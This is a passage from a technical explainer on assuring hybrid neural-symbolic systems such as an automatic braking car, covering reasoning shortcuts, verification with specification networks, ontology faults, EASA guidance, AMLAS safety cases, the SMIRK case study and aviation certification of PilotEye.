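Suppose the engineers want fewer false alarms, so they give the braking rule five conditions. The car brakes if an object is a person, in the path, at road level (not on a bridge above), in front of any barrier, and real (not a poster or a reflection). The network decides all five conditions and gets each one wrong in 1 per cent of encounters.

At least one premise is then wrong in up to 5 per cent of encounters. The figure is exactly 5 per cent if the errors never coincide, 4.9 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵) if they are independent, and 1 per cent if they always coincide. This calculation does not involve the rule, so making the rule more exact cannot reduce the figure.

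But a wrong premise does not always lead to a wrong conclusion. With independent errors, the results depend on how the rule combines its conditions:

| Conditions that are really true | Rule needs all five | Rule needs any one |
|---|---|---|
| All five | Fails to brake in 4.9% | Almost never wrong |
| Four | Brakes wrongly in 0.96% | Almost never wrong |
| One | Almost never wrong | Fails to brake in 0.96% |
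| None | Almost never wrong | Brakes wrongly in 4.9% |

Requiring all five conditions before the car brakes prevents false alarms, but an error in any one symbol can then stop the car from braking for a real pedestrian. As a result, the car fails to brake for 490 pedestrians in 10,000, when the target is one. To be sure of meeting the target, the engineers would have to reduce the error rate of each symbol to one in 50,000. Confirming that rate takes about 150,000 encounters without an error, whereas testing the whole chain would establish the miss rate with about 30,000.

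The problem remains if the network passes probabilities to the rule instead of yes-or-no symbols. Suppose the network gives each of the five conditions a probability of 0.9, the rule multiplies them, and the braking threshold is 0.7. The product is about 0.59, so the car does not brake even though each condition is very likely true.

### When logic can detect a wrong symbol

A reasoner detects a wrong symbol only if the axioms forbid the resulting combination of symbols. Suppose the axioms state that a traffic light always shows exactly one of red, yellow and green, and the network outputs yes or no for each colour. Any single error then leaves either no colour or two, and the reasoner reports a contradiction. Two errors can turn red into green, which the axioms allow, so the reasoner detects neither.

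In countries where red and yellow also appear together, there are four permitted combinations, and any one of three symbols can be wrong in each, which gives twelve possible single errors. Four of these produce another permitted combination. For example, if the network wrongly adds yellow to red, its report is false but consistent.

Bank account numbers use the same principle. They include check digits, which carry no new information but make most mistyped numbers invalid. The braking car's symbols "person" and "in the path" have no such redundancy. Both people and other objects can be in the path or beside it, so all four combinations occur and logic cannot detect an error in either symbol.

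The lidar monitor can supply the missing redundancy. Engineers can require the detector to classify any solid object the monitor reports in the path as a person, vehicle, animal or obstacle. If the detector reports nothing there, it violates the requirement, and the car can brake without knowing which sensor is wrong.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

A test of the whole chain measures only the final answers, so it cannot reveal a reasoning shortcut, in which wrong symbols lead to right answers. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research on shortcuts and illustrates them with a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light.

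Developers train the network on dashcam pictures labelled only "stop" or "go", with no labels for pedestrians or lights. The network may then learn to report a red light when there is a pedestrian, and vice versa. Its final answers are all still correct, because either symbol leads to "stop" under the rule.

Engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance, with an additional rule that in an emergency the vehicle may go if there is no pedestrian:

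| On the road | Network reports | Car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stops (right) | Goes (wrong) |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stops (right) | Stops (wrong) |
| Both | Both | Stops (right) | Stops (right) |
| Neither | Neither | Goes (right) | Goes (right) |

The ambulance drives at the pedestrian, although both rules are correct and the weights are unchanged. Landgrebe's exact final step works perfectly but cannot prevent this, because the error occurs earlier. The shortcut also makes the original car's explanations false. After stopping for a pedestrian, the car would record a red light as the reason, and an assessor who read the derivation would find every step valid.

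The braking car's detector largely avoids this problem because its developers train it on labelled pedestrians and cyclists. Suppose they instead trained it through a logic program, using only the final decision to brake or not. With the rules "brake if a pedestrian is in the path" and "brake if a cyclist is in the path", the network could swap the two symbols and still produce the right decision. The mistake might surface only years later, when someone added a rule about how much room to leave when passing a cyclist.

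### Counting the possible shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, show how to count the shortcuts a task allows. Let g be a true combination of symbols, such as "pedestrian, no red light". Let α(g) be the combination that the network reports for it, and let β be the rule that turns symbols into an answer. Training on the answers alone cannot exclude any map α for which:

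β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

One of these maps is correct, and the others are shortcuts. In the driving example, the network has to report "neither" as "neither", or the car would stop for no reason. It can report each of the other three combinations (a pedestrian, a red light, or both) as any of those three. That gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps, of which 26 are shortcuts.

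Four factors determine this number:

- **The rule.** If each combination of symbols led to a different answer, there would be no shortcuts.
- **The data.** If the training pictures never show a pedestrian and a red light together, the network can report that combination as anything, and the number of shortcuts rises to 35. Even complete data only bring it down to 26.
- **The network's design.** If one part of the network receives only the traffic light and another only the people, they cannot swap symbols, and this rule allows no shortcuts. But something first has to find the light and the people in the picture, and that step can make mistakes too.
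- **The training objective.** A penalty for wrong symbols excludes more maps, but requires labels for the symbols.

A second task can exclude most of the shortcuts. Suppose the car also has to sound a warning whenever there is a pedestrian, and the developers train the network on both answers. Only three shortcuts remain, and in all of them the network reports pedestrians correctly and misreads the red light only when a pedestrian is present. The ambulance could safely use this network, because the ambulance's extra rule depends on the pedestrian. An assessor should therefore check both how many shortcuts remain and which symbols they affect.

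Counting shortcuts by hand soon becomes impossible, because two yes-or-no symbols allow 256 maps, three allow about 17 million, and five allow more than 10 to the power of 48. The 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues describes countrss, a program that estimates the number of shortcuts with a stated accuracy. It is part of rsbench, a collection of test tasks and tools that Bortolotti and colleagues published in 2024. To keep the calculation manageable, countrss assumes that the network processes each symbol separately, so its estimate can be too low for a network that processes the whole picture at once.

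Takemura and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure that checks whether the rules allow only the intended map. It gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a number. Both tools need only the rules, the symbols and the combinations in the data, so developers can use them before training anything.

### What the remedies achieve

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues showed experimentally that shortcuts are common. They trained networks to add two handwritten digits, using only the sums as labels. The data contained every pair of digits, and they kept 30 accurate networks for each of three training methods. Between 83 and 100 per cent of these had learned a shortcut, but no network did when it had to read each digit separately.

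Reading digits separately was no longer enough when the training data contained only 16 of the 100 pairs. The researchers then tried three further remedies:

- labels for the symbols
- an entropy penalty, which encourages the network to use all its symbols about equally often
- a reconstruction penalty, which requires a second network to redraw the picture from the symbols and some information about style

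They also tried the first two remedies on a set of real driving scenes with 21 symbols and four actions, such as stopping or turning left. For DeepProbLog, which computes the answers with a logic program, the scores out of 100 were:

| Task | Remedy | Final answers | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | None | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Digits | Symbol labels | 84.9 | 0.1 |
| Digits | Entropy penalty | 98.1 | 0.1 |
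| Digits | Labels and entropy | 91.9 | 88.0 |
| Digits | All three | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| Driving | None | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving | Entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Driving | Symbol labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Driving | Labels and entropy | 68.3 | 61.7 |

A developer who looked only at the final answers would choose the entropy penalty for both tasks. On the digits, the network trained with it had the best final score but got almost every symbol wrong. In the driving scenes, symbol labels raised the symbol score by 21 points but made the actions slightly worse. The symbols were still poor, partly because some left-turn labels were wrong.

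The best combination also depends on the training method. With labels and the entropy penalty, the symbol score on the digits was 98.6 for Logic Tensor Networks but 41.5 for the semantic loss. A carmaker therefore cannot adopt a remedy just because it worked in another project, and has to measure the symbols in its own project.

Training on two tasks worked well with all three methods. In another experiment with digits, networks trained only on sums scored 0 on the symbols, those trained only on products scored 38 to 78, and those trained on both scored 98 to 100. The carmaker's difficulty is finding a second task that depends on the same symbols and distinguishes between them.

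Labels are the most direct remedy, but excluding every shortcut may require labels for every combination of symbols, according to the 2025 overview. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) reduce the number of labels needed by comparing each new picture with a few labelled examples of each symbol. In theory, this excludes as many shortcuts as full labelling if the pictures for each symbol form a separate cluster inside the network. The method did not exclude all shortcuts in the driving scenes, where one picture may contain a light, several people and a parked car.

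Developers could also have a large vision model label the symbols. Marconato and colleagues warn that such models sometimes get even basic concepts wrong. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but the carmaker would still have to check a sample of the labels against human ones.

### Networks that report doubtful symbols

If some shortcuts remain, the system can still indicate which symbols are doubtful. A method called bears trains several networks, usually five to ten, and encourages them to assign different meanings to the symbols while still giving the right final answers. In the driving example, one network might swap pedestrians and red lights while another gets them right. Their averaged predictions then have low confidence for both symbols but high confidence for green lights, on which the networks agree.

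The bears method does not remove the shortcuts, but it shows developers which pictures to label first. Developers needed fewer labels with bears than when they relied on a single network's uncertainty. NeSyDM, which van Krieken and colleagues published in 2026, has a similar effect with one model. It matched or beat bears at estimating its own uncertainty and at identifying symbols correctly under new conditions.

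Uncertain symbols can cause a new problem, because many hybrids treat the symbols as independent. Suppose a scene contains only a pedestrian, and the network cannot tell whether to call it "pedestrian only" or "red light only". If it gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, the car should certainly stop. But a network that stores a separate probability of 0.5 for each symbol also allows for neither being present:

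P(neither) = (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25

The probability of stopping falls from 1 to 0.75. If the car's threshold were 0.8, it would drive on, even though both possible readings of the scene require it to stop. BEARS and NeSyDM avoid this by letting the symbols depend on each other.

### Proofs that cover both parts

A verifier for ordinary networks cannot prove that the car brakes for every pedestrian, because nobody can write the condition "there is a pedestrian" as a formula about pixels. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, propose using a second network for this condition. They call it a specification network. For the braking car, the property might be:

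for every image x: if pedestrian(x) ≥ 0.5, then brake(x) ≥ 0.5

Here pedestrian(x) is the output of the specification network and brake(x) is the output of the system under test. Both networks receive the same image, so engineers can join them into one. An ordinary verifier then searches for an image on which pedestrian(x) is at least 0.5 and brake(x) is below 0.5. If it proves that no such image exists, the property holds.

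The main weakness is that the verifier can find a counterexample but cannot determine which network is wrong. Suppose an "image" is a single number x between 0 and 1, with pedestrian(x) = x + 0.1 and brake(x) = x. The verifier finds the counterexample x = 0.45, where the first network detects a pedestrian (0.55) but the car does not brake (0.45). An engineer has to look at the image, and if it resembles no real street scene, the counterexample may not matter.

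A successful proof can be more misleading than a counterexample, because it does not cover pedestrians the specification network misses. If that network misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the car could miss ten in 10,000, ten times its target, without violating the property. A specification network that never reported a pedestrian would make the property true for any car. If both networks learned from the same pictures, they are likely to miss the same people, such as those with an unfamiliar walking frame.

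The specification network therefore needs its own test data, developers and measured error rate. Its symbols must also have the right meaning. If a shortcut has swapped pedestrians and red lights, a proof that the car always stops for "pedestrians" shows only that it stops for red lights.

Joining the networks also makes the proof harder. If both consist of ReLUs, so does the combined network, and the problem remains NP-complete, but the number of on-off patterns is the product of the two networks' numbers. The object detector in the 2026 verification competition was small and simplified even though it had no specification network attached.

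Engineers may instead want to prove that small changes to an image cannot change the hybrid's decision. For a hybrid that calculates with probabilities, the proof has to carry bounds through the network and then through the rules. Suppose a verifier proves the following for every image close to a given one:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.70 |
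| Probability of a cyclist | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Probability of something harmless | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Probability that the object is in the path | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The braking probability is the probability that the object is a pedestrian or cyclist, multiplied by the probability that it is in the path. Using the lowest value of each gives (0.50 + 0.20) × 0.85 = 0.595, which is too low to prove that the car brakes at a threshold of 0.7. The proof succeeds when it takes into account how the symbols depend on each other. The probabilities of "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "harmless" always add up to 1, and "harmless" is at most 0.15, so "pedestrian" and "cyclist" together are at least 0.85. The braking probability is therefore at least 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225.

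The rules add to the difficulty because calculating the exact probability of an answer is a #P-complete counting problem, and no fast general method is known for such problems. The bounds pass quickly through a compiled circuit like DeepProbLog's, but only if the rules compile into a small one.

### Faults in the ontology and changes in the world

All these methods assume that the rules are correct. A fault in the ontology can turn correct symbols into a wrong conclusion, and testing the network alone will not reveal it. Suppose engineers add an axiom that nobody standing upright moves faster than 15 km/h, to reduce false alarms. That was nearly true before electric scooters became common. Now the detector may correctly report a person on a scooter approaching at 20 km/h, and the axiom will make the system discard the report.

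A contradiction causes a different failure, because in classical logic every statement follows from it. If the network classifies object 17 as both a pedestrian and a cyclist, and an axiom forbids this, both "brake" and "do not brake" follow. A typical reasoner therefore reports the contradiction and stops returning results, which leaves the car without a decision. Engineers have to remove one of the conflicting symbols before the rules run, or specify a safe action for this case.

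In the logic behind OWL, a new axiom can add conclusions but cannot withdraw any. Engineers who discover the scooter problem therefore cannot fix it by adding an exception. They have to delete or weaken the wrong axiom, then check everything that depended on it.

A reasoner can help by listing the important conclusions before and after the change, so that an engineer can review the differences. The team can also keep a list of questions with known answers and run it after every change:

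| Question | Required answer |
|---|---|
| Can a child ride a bicycle? | Yes |
| Is every wheelchair user a person? | Yes |
| Can a person in the path move at 20 km/h? | Yes |
| Can an object be both a person and a vehicle? | No |

Such a list catches known mistakes that return but not new kinds of road user, so someone has to watch for changes in traffic law, vehicles and behaviour, and add questions about them. The monitoring records may help, because a new kind of object is likely to cause repeated disagreements between the lidar and the detector.

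A change to a rule may also require new evidence about the network. The ambulance rule changed no weights, but it made distinguishing pedestrians from red lights critical for the first time. In another example, from the 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues, developers retrain a network that already confuses pedestrians with red lights so that it also handles stop signs. The network may extend this confusion by learning to treat stop signs as red lights too.

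### EASA's approach to symbolic and hybrid systems

In the presentation *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller describes "logic- and knowledge-based" AI as solving problems by drawing inferences from a logic or knowledge base. The category includes reasoners, expert systems and some search methods. Hybrid AI combines these techniques with machine learning.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, EASA's new guidance on knowledge-based AI applies when an engine draws its own inferences from a knowledge base. If programmers write each rule into the code and can trace it, the program is conventional software, so the braking car's single rule, written as one line of code, would fall outside the guidance. A reasoner that applied the same rule together with 2,000 axioms would be covered, because it could derive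 conclusions that no engineer had written down.

For these systems, the proposed issue introduces knowledge-based assurance alongside learning assurance. Developers must show that the knowledge base is correct and complete, as they do for training data. They follow the same W-shaped process, with the knowledge base in the first V. EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning or reasoning system, so it asks applicants to define the operating conditions precisely and control the remaining uncertainty.

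Completeness is the harder of the two to demonstrate, because a reasoner cannot find gaps. An applicant can only show that it compared the ontology with accident reports, recordings and the approved operating conditions and explain why it stopped looking.

None of this is binding yet. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency's first proposed rules cover only supervised and unsupervised learning, with knowledge-based and hybrid systems to follow. An applicant with a hybrid has draft guidance for both halves, but should therefore agree early with EASA on how to assess the connection between them.

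EASA also requires an engineering tool to have its own approval (qualification) if a safety-related activity relies on the tool's unverified output. The tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a reasoner finds a contradiction, an engineer can follow the derivation to confirm it, but nobody can easily confirm by hand that 2,000 axioms contain no contradiction. For a finding of no contradiction, the applicant would have to qualify the reasoner or check the result with an independent method.

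### What an assessor can ask for, in order

The checks below start with those that take the least effort. The first three require only documents and can be done before training. The later checks depend on them, since testing the symbol "pedestrian" is of little use if the ontology defines the word wrongly.

1. **A list of symbols.** For each symbol, the developer states which sensor, network or rule produces it, whether the training data contained labels for it, and which rules use it. The car's speed comes from wheel sensors and needs only conventional evidence. "Person" needs all the checks that follow.
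2. **A review of the ontology.** The developer runs a reasoner and the list of questions with known answers. People who know the traffic review the axioms, above all those that allow the system to discard a detection.
3. **A count of possible shortcuts.** This applies to every symbol that the network learns without labels. If any shortcuts remain, the developer names the affected symbols and bars other rules from using them until there is separate evidence of what they mean.
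4. **The error rate of each symbol.** Testers use labelled pictures that the developers have not seen. They include cases in which a confusion would not change the final answer, such as a pedestrian without a red light. A test for gross confusion can be small. A network that is wrong in one such picture in ten has less than a 5 per cent chance of getting 29 in a row right.
5. **Deliberate faults.** Testers feed wrong, missing and contradictory symbols into the rules and record what the car does. This shows which errors the logic catches and whether the car has a safe response when the reasoner gives no answer.
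6. **A test of the whole chain.** For the braking car, this means about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss, using the installed version. Only this test includes the way in which errors in different symbols coincide.
7. **The assumptions behind each proof.** The developer identifies every network that helps to define a proved property and supplies its error rate and the source of its training data. The assessor does not accept the proof as evidence for a miss rate lower than that network's own.
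8. **A procedure for changes.** Before anyone adds or alters a rule, the developer lists the symbols it uses and repeats the third and fourth checks for them, even if the network stays the same. The deliberate faults and the test of the whole chain follow if the new rule can start, stop or delay braking.

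## Arguing the case to an assessor and keeping the approval valid

The carmaker now has test reports, proofs, an ontology review and a list of symbols, but an assessor could not tell from the files alone which document deals with which danger. A safety case connects each document to the danger it addresses. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* defines a safety case in the usual way, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

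A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that link them. A carmaker might claim that its car's detector misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000, and offer as evidence a report on 30,000 test encounters without a miss. The argument is that the encounters were independent, resembled real traffic and tested the version of the detector installed in the car. If the test used an older version, the report would still be accurate but would not support the claim.

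Engineers usually draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top:

| Shape | Meaning | Example from the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Goal (a claim) | The car misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 |
| Parallelogram | Strategy for dividing a goal into smaller ones | Argue separately about the detector, the rules and the whole chain |
| Circle | Solution (evidence) | Report on 30,000 test encounters |
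| Rounded rectangle | Context | The approved light, weather and speeds |
| Oval marked A | Assumption | The tyres allow 8 m/s² on a dry road |
| Oval marked J | Justification | Why the test encounters represent real traffic |
| Diamond under a goal | Not yet developed | Nobody has tested the car with a trailer |

The tree of goals has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs. An assessor therefore has to judge whether the smaller goals together establish the larger one, which is most of an assessor's work.

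### What each stage of AMLAS adds

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. It provides a GSN template for each of its six stages and requires 34 documents in all.

| Stage | What the developers do | Evidence added |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which system safety requirements the learned part must meet | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the learned part |
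| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements | The requirements, and results of expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check three separate data sets | Data requirements with reasons, a log of decisions, validation results |
| 4. Learning | Train several models and choose one | The model, a development log, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Have independent people test or prove each requirement | Results, and a log of how they kept their data from the developers |
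| 6. Deployment | Install the model and test the complete system | A log of expected errors, and results in realistic scenarios |

In the first stage, the detector may be given a weaker requirement if a lidar monitor also watches the road, but the scoping argument must explain why. The fourth stage records choices that test scores alone cannot settle. For example, if five candidate models all meet the minimum accuracy for every class but each is best at a different class, the log must state why the team chose one of them.

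In the last stage, developers predict how the model will fail and show that the system tolerates those failures. For example, a detector may lose a pedestrian who walks behind a lamp post. Since the person is still there, the software can keep them in its records for a few more images.

AMLAS covers only the learned component, and mainly supervised learning that ends before the product enters service. It assumes that the requirements passed down from the system level are correct. It also leaves some goals undeveloped, including the claim that the component will keep meeting its requirements in operation. The argument for a hybrid system needs another branch for its rules and ontology, and one for what its symbols mean.

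### SMIRK, a complete published case

SMIRK's developers believe that their work on the simulated emergency brake is the first full application of AMLAS by outsiders. The system's radar looks for objects that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and a second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images unlike the training data. The car brakes only if the object passes both checks. Besides the narrow conditions described earlier, SMIRK's specification limits the car to 70 km/h and assumes that the pedestrian moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

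The team generated all its data in the simulator. Eight human figures each walked through 616 scenarios, and simple shapes such as cones and cubes stood in for things the car should not brake for. No figure appeared in more than one data set. The verification set contained a businesswoman, a boy and a construction worker, whom the network had never seen, and engineers from a company that had not trained the network ran the tests. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* reports these results on 208,884 verification images:

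| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The network alone produced too many false detections. The anomaly detector solved that problem but also rejected real people. The number of images with a missed pedestrian within 80 metres rose from 210 to 2,972, though the totals stayed within the limits.

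In the published breakdown, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were images of the construction worker. The counts imply that SMIRK missed him in more than 8 per cent of the images within 50 metres, which is above the 7 per cent limit. The developers checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but not for him. An assessor who asked for the same check on every figure would have found the problem quickly.

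The team also tested the complete system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the person started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. SMIRK never braked for a shape. The developers state that the 25 scenarios cover every pair of values, but they can't, because six pedestrian figures and five walking directions make 30 pairs. The construction worker also never starts in the middle of the road.

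SMIRK's developers acknowledge the limits of their safety case. They warn against using the system in a real vehicle, and they have not analysed how the evidence would carry over to one. Their simulated roads contain only what the team put there, so the evidence on false alarms covers a few shapes and no bushes, signs or shadows. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature. The three verification figures come from 1,848 walks in total, so even a perfect score would rule out only miss rates above about one in 600.

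The industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so the team removed most of the record of who contributed what. A real assessor would need that record to judge whether the verification was independent.

### Checking the paperwork with an ontology

SMIRK's written requirements also limit repeated misses. The network may miss the pedestrian two or more times in at most 1 per cent of five-image sequences. The tables of results apply a limit of 3 per cent instead. With the anomaly detector, the measured rate was 2.3 per cent, which is within the limit in the tables but exceeds the one in the written requirements.

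Inconsistent documents can end a certification attempt. *Using Ontologies in Formal Developments Targeting Certification* (Brucker and Wolff, 2019) describes an attempt to certify the security of PikeOS, a commercial operating system. Wolff was on the team that proved properties of it. The evaluator was impressed by the proofs but found so many inconsistencies in the documents that he could not evaluate the product. Some informal definitions did not match the formal model, and the model of the implementation did not match what the team had tested. The company eventually gave up and started again with a later version.

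Their remedy is Isabelle/DOF, an extension of the proof assistant Isabelle. It uses a document ontology, which describes the parts of a certification file just as a domain ontology describes pedestrians and roads. Brucker and Wolff wrote one for much of CENELEC 50128, the European standard for railway software. Their ontology defines a requirement as a class of text with an optional long name and a list of the people who have to work with it. Other text and code can refer to a requirement by its label.

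They applied the method to a train's odometer, which calculates position, speed and acceleration from the turning of a wheel. Other functions depend on it, such as the decision to release the doors. The work proceeded in four phases:

1. The team brought the informal descriptions into a single source.
2. They added formal definitions of the terms.
3. They proved that the design and code fit those definitions.
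4. They labelled each piece with the concepts of the standard.

While an engineer types, the software rejects any reference to something that does not exist or has the wrong type. If the engineer cites a test report where the standard calls for a requirement, an error appears at once. The software can also insert numbers and theorems into the text directly from the formal part, so nobody has to copy them by hand.

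The braking car's makers could use such a system to enforce rules of their own:

- Every safety requirement has at least one result attached to it.
- Every result names the software version tested, and that version is the one for sale.
- Each limit is stored in one place, and every table takes it from there.

The last rule would have caught SMIRK's two limits. But the checks work only within one integrated collection of files, and most companies keep their evidence in separate Word and Excel documents, often at several suppliers.

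A fully consistent file does not show that the product is safe. If the carmaker mistakenly stores the limit on missed pedestrians as one in 1,000, every document will contain the same wrong number. The software can confirm that a test report exists and has the right type, but not that the testers drove in the rain as recorded, or that 30,000 encounters were enough.

### What authorities have approved so far

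The most advanced public case in civil aviation is PilotEye, by the Swiss company Daedalean and the American avionics maker Avidyne. A camera on a small aircraft films the sky ahead, and a neural network scans the footage for other aircraft, gliders and birds, including those that send no radio signal. The pilot decides what to do. The makers are seeking approval at level C, the highest that EASA currently accepts for a machine-learning component.

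The expected approval date has slipped repeatedly. Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021, with EASA validating the work at the same time, according to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* reported that the company expected approval by early 2025. By June 2025, sponsored text published by AIN (2025) gave the expected date as the end of that year. By then, both regulators had made several week-long visits and completed two of the four audits that aviation software normally goes through.

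In October 2025, *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article by the American pilots' association AOPA, described the project as being at the same stage, with the third audit due to have begun that summer. No safety-critical AI had yet been certified in civil aviation. The defence company Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean in January 2026, and the report by Aerospace Testing International mentions no certificate for PilotEye. None has come to light since, but this does not mean that regulators refused one. The four years of work on this advisory system for small aircraft still give a fair idea of the effort certification involves.

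The FAA has authorised another product that contains machine learning, Universal Avionics' Aperture. AVweb's *Universal Avionics Receives TSO Approval For Aperture* describes it as combining cameras, sensors and machine learning for tasks such as obstacle detection and taxi guidance. The authorisation lets the company start serial production. It is unclear whether the FAA assessed the learned functions or only the equipment that manages the video, so Aperture is weak evidence that learned functions can be approved.

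For road vehicles, the Dutch approval of Tesla's driver assistance remains the clearest example of an authority accepting a largely learned system. As with PilotEye, a person remains responsible for the result.

### What private auditors find

A company can also ask a private body to audit its system. The technical inspection group TÜV Austria has developed an audit catalogue for machine learning since 2019, together with a university institute in Linz. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, explain that its core has three parts:

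- a precise statistical definition of where the system will be used
- minimum performance requirements that depend on the risk
- a statistical test on independent samples from that area of use

The auditors also examine the team's competence, the handling of data and the plans for monitoring. Other schemes concentrate on how a company works. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) mentions one from LNE, the French national testing laboratory, that certifies machine-learning processes. A good process makes a good detector more likely, but measuring how many pedestrians the detector misses requires testing the detector itself.

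TÜV Austria's auditors name four common faults, each of which could affect the braking car. Training data leaks into testing. The definition of the area of use is too loose, such as "European roads" with no mention of snow. Developers neglect biases, as SMIRK's developers did with the construction worker. Companies also have no way to notice when conditions drift away from those in the training data.

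All four are ordinary planning lapses that need no new theory to fix. But the auditors do not say how often they occur, and TÜV Austria and its partners sell this kind of audit through a joint venture. Their certificate is not a legal approval. In 2025 the detailed scheme for assessing products under the EU AI Act did not yet exist, and Schweighofer and colleagues hope to influence it.

### Confirmation bias and scarce expertise

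The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long objected to safety cases because a team arguing that its product is safe tends to collect evidence in favour and explain away the rest. The best-known example is the British Nimrod, a military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that its safety case was full of errors and that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

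SMIRK shows a milder form of this. Its developers were careful and published everything. They expected children to be the difficult group, so they analysed children in depth and found that the requirements held, but the same table also contained the figures for the construction worker.

Defenders of safety cases reply that a written argument at least gives critics something to attack. Readers can find SMIRK's weak points because its developers published the counts, which a statement of compliance alone would have left out. AMLAS also gives the verification team, unlike the developers, the task of looking for realistic ways to make the model fail. The carmaker could go further and pay a separate group to write a case that the car is unsafe, then give the assessor both cases.

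This reply is convincing only if the assessor has the time and knowledge to look for weak points. Many assessors know conventional software much better than machine learning, and even the vocabulary can mislead them. In SMIRK, a detection counts as correct if the area shared by the network's box and the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. If the network finds a distant child but draws the box too small, the result counts as a false positive, even though braking would be right. The developers needed a good deal of time to agree on such terms, and they recommend training for any team that uses them.

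Authorities are responding by learning together. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told AOPA that the FAA and EASA watch each other's progress to stay aligned from the beginning. TÜV Austria works with university researchers for similar reasons. A developer can help by reporting results in terms any safety engineer understands, such as missed pedestrians per 10,000 encounters for each kind of person. But an assessor who learns about a method mainly from the applicant cannot easily challenge it, so authorities also need in-house experts.

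### What to repeat after a change

Gouverneur told Vertical, a helicopter magazine, that Daedalean trains its algorithm on one data set, verifies it on another and then locks it. The company can issue an improved version from time to time, which it tests and validates before maintenance staff install it on the ground.

AMLAS requires developers to go through the deployment stage again for every update. How much else they must repeat depends on what has changed. For the braking car, a reasonable division would be:

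| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that can probably stay |
|---|---|---|
| More training pictures | Data checks, verification, the whole-chain test, shared failures with the monitor | Requirements, ontology, tests of the rules |
| A new camera | All of the above, and the relevance of the old pictures | Most requirements, ontology |
| Sale in a new country | Hazards, requirements, data and tests for its roads | Evidence that the code matches the model |
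| A new processor, same weights | Timing, rounding, comparison of outputs, tests in the car | Data and training evidence |
| A new rule | Ontology review, error rates of the symbols it uses, deliberate faults | Evidence about other symbols |

A safety case makes this division easier because its links show which claims depend on the item that changed. Brucker and Wolff designed their system partly for that purpose. A program can list every claim that depends on a replaced data set, but an engineer has to decide which still hold.

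Cars already on the road can help supply the 30,000 new encounters that each retrained version needs. In a shadow deployment, which AMLAS suggests as a form of integration testing, the new version runs beside the approved one but does not control anything. If 100,000 cars each have three relevant encounters a year, they produce 30,000 in about five weeks. Someone still has to work out from the recordings where the pedestrians were. If the new and old detectors both miss the same person, the car's log does not mark the encounter.

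The carmaker can also use data from service to detect drift in conditions, add to the log of known errors and provide new training material. It should decide in advance which recordings to use for training and which to keep for testing. It should not estimate the miss rate from recordings saved only because the lidar and the detector disagreed, since these are the hard cases. Gouverneur said that Daedalean did not yet use data from its customers but might consider it.

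### When an approval lapses

Approvals rarely expire on a fixed date. In the EU, a carmaker has to report changes to the authority that granted the type-approval, and the authority decides whether to extend the approval or require a new one. The Dutch authority's decision on Tesla's speed margin concerned such a change. An approval can also end because stricter rules take effect or the authority withdraws it. In aviation, the certificate holder classifies each design change as minor or major, and major changes need fresh approval.

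Retraining fits these procedures badly because it can change the answer to any image without changing the product's description. Some regulators therefore let developers get planned changes approved in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts a "predetermined change control plan" for medical devices, in which the maker states what it will retrain, how it will test the result and what score the new version must reach. Updates that follow the plan need no new application. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but does not count changes that the first assessment already covered. The carmaker could propose such a plan to its own authority, though the plan would have to include the whole-chain test for every update.

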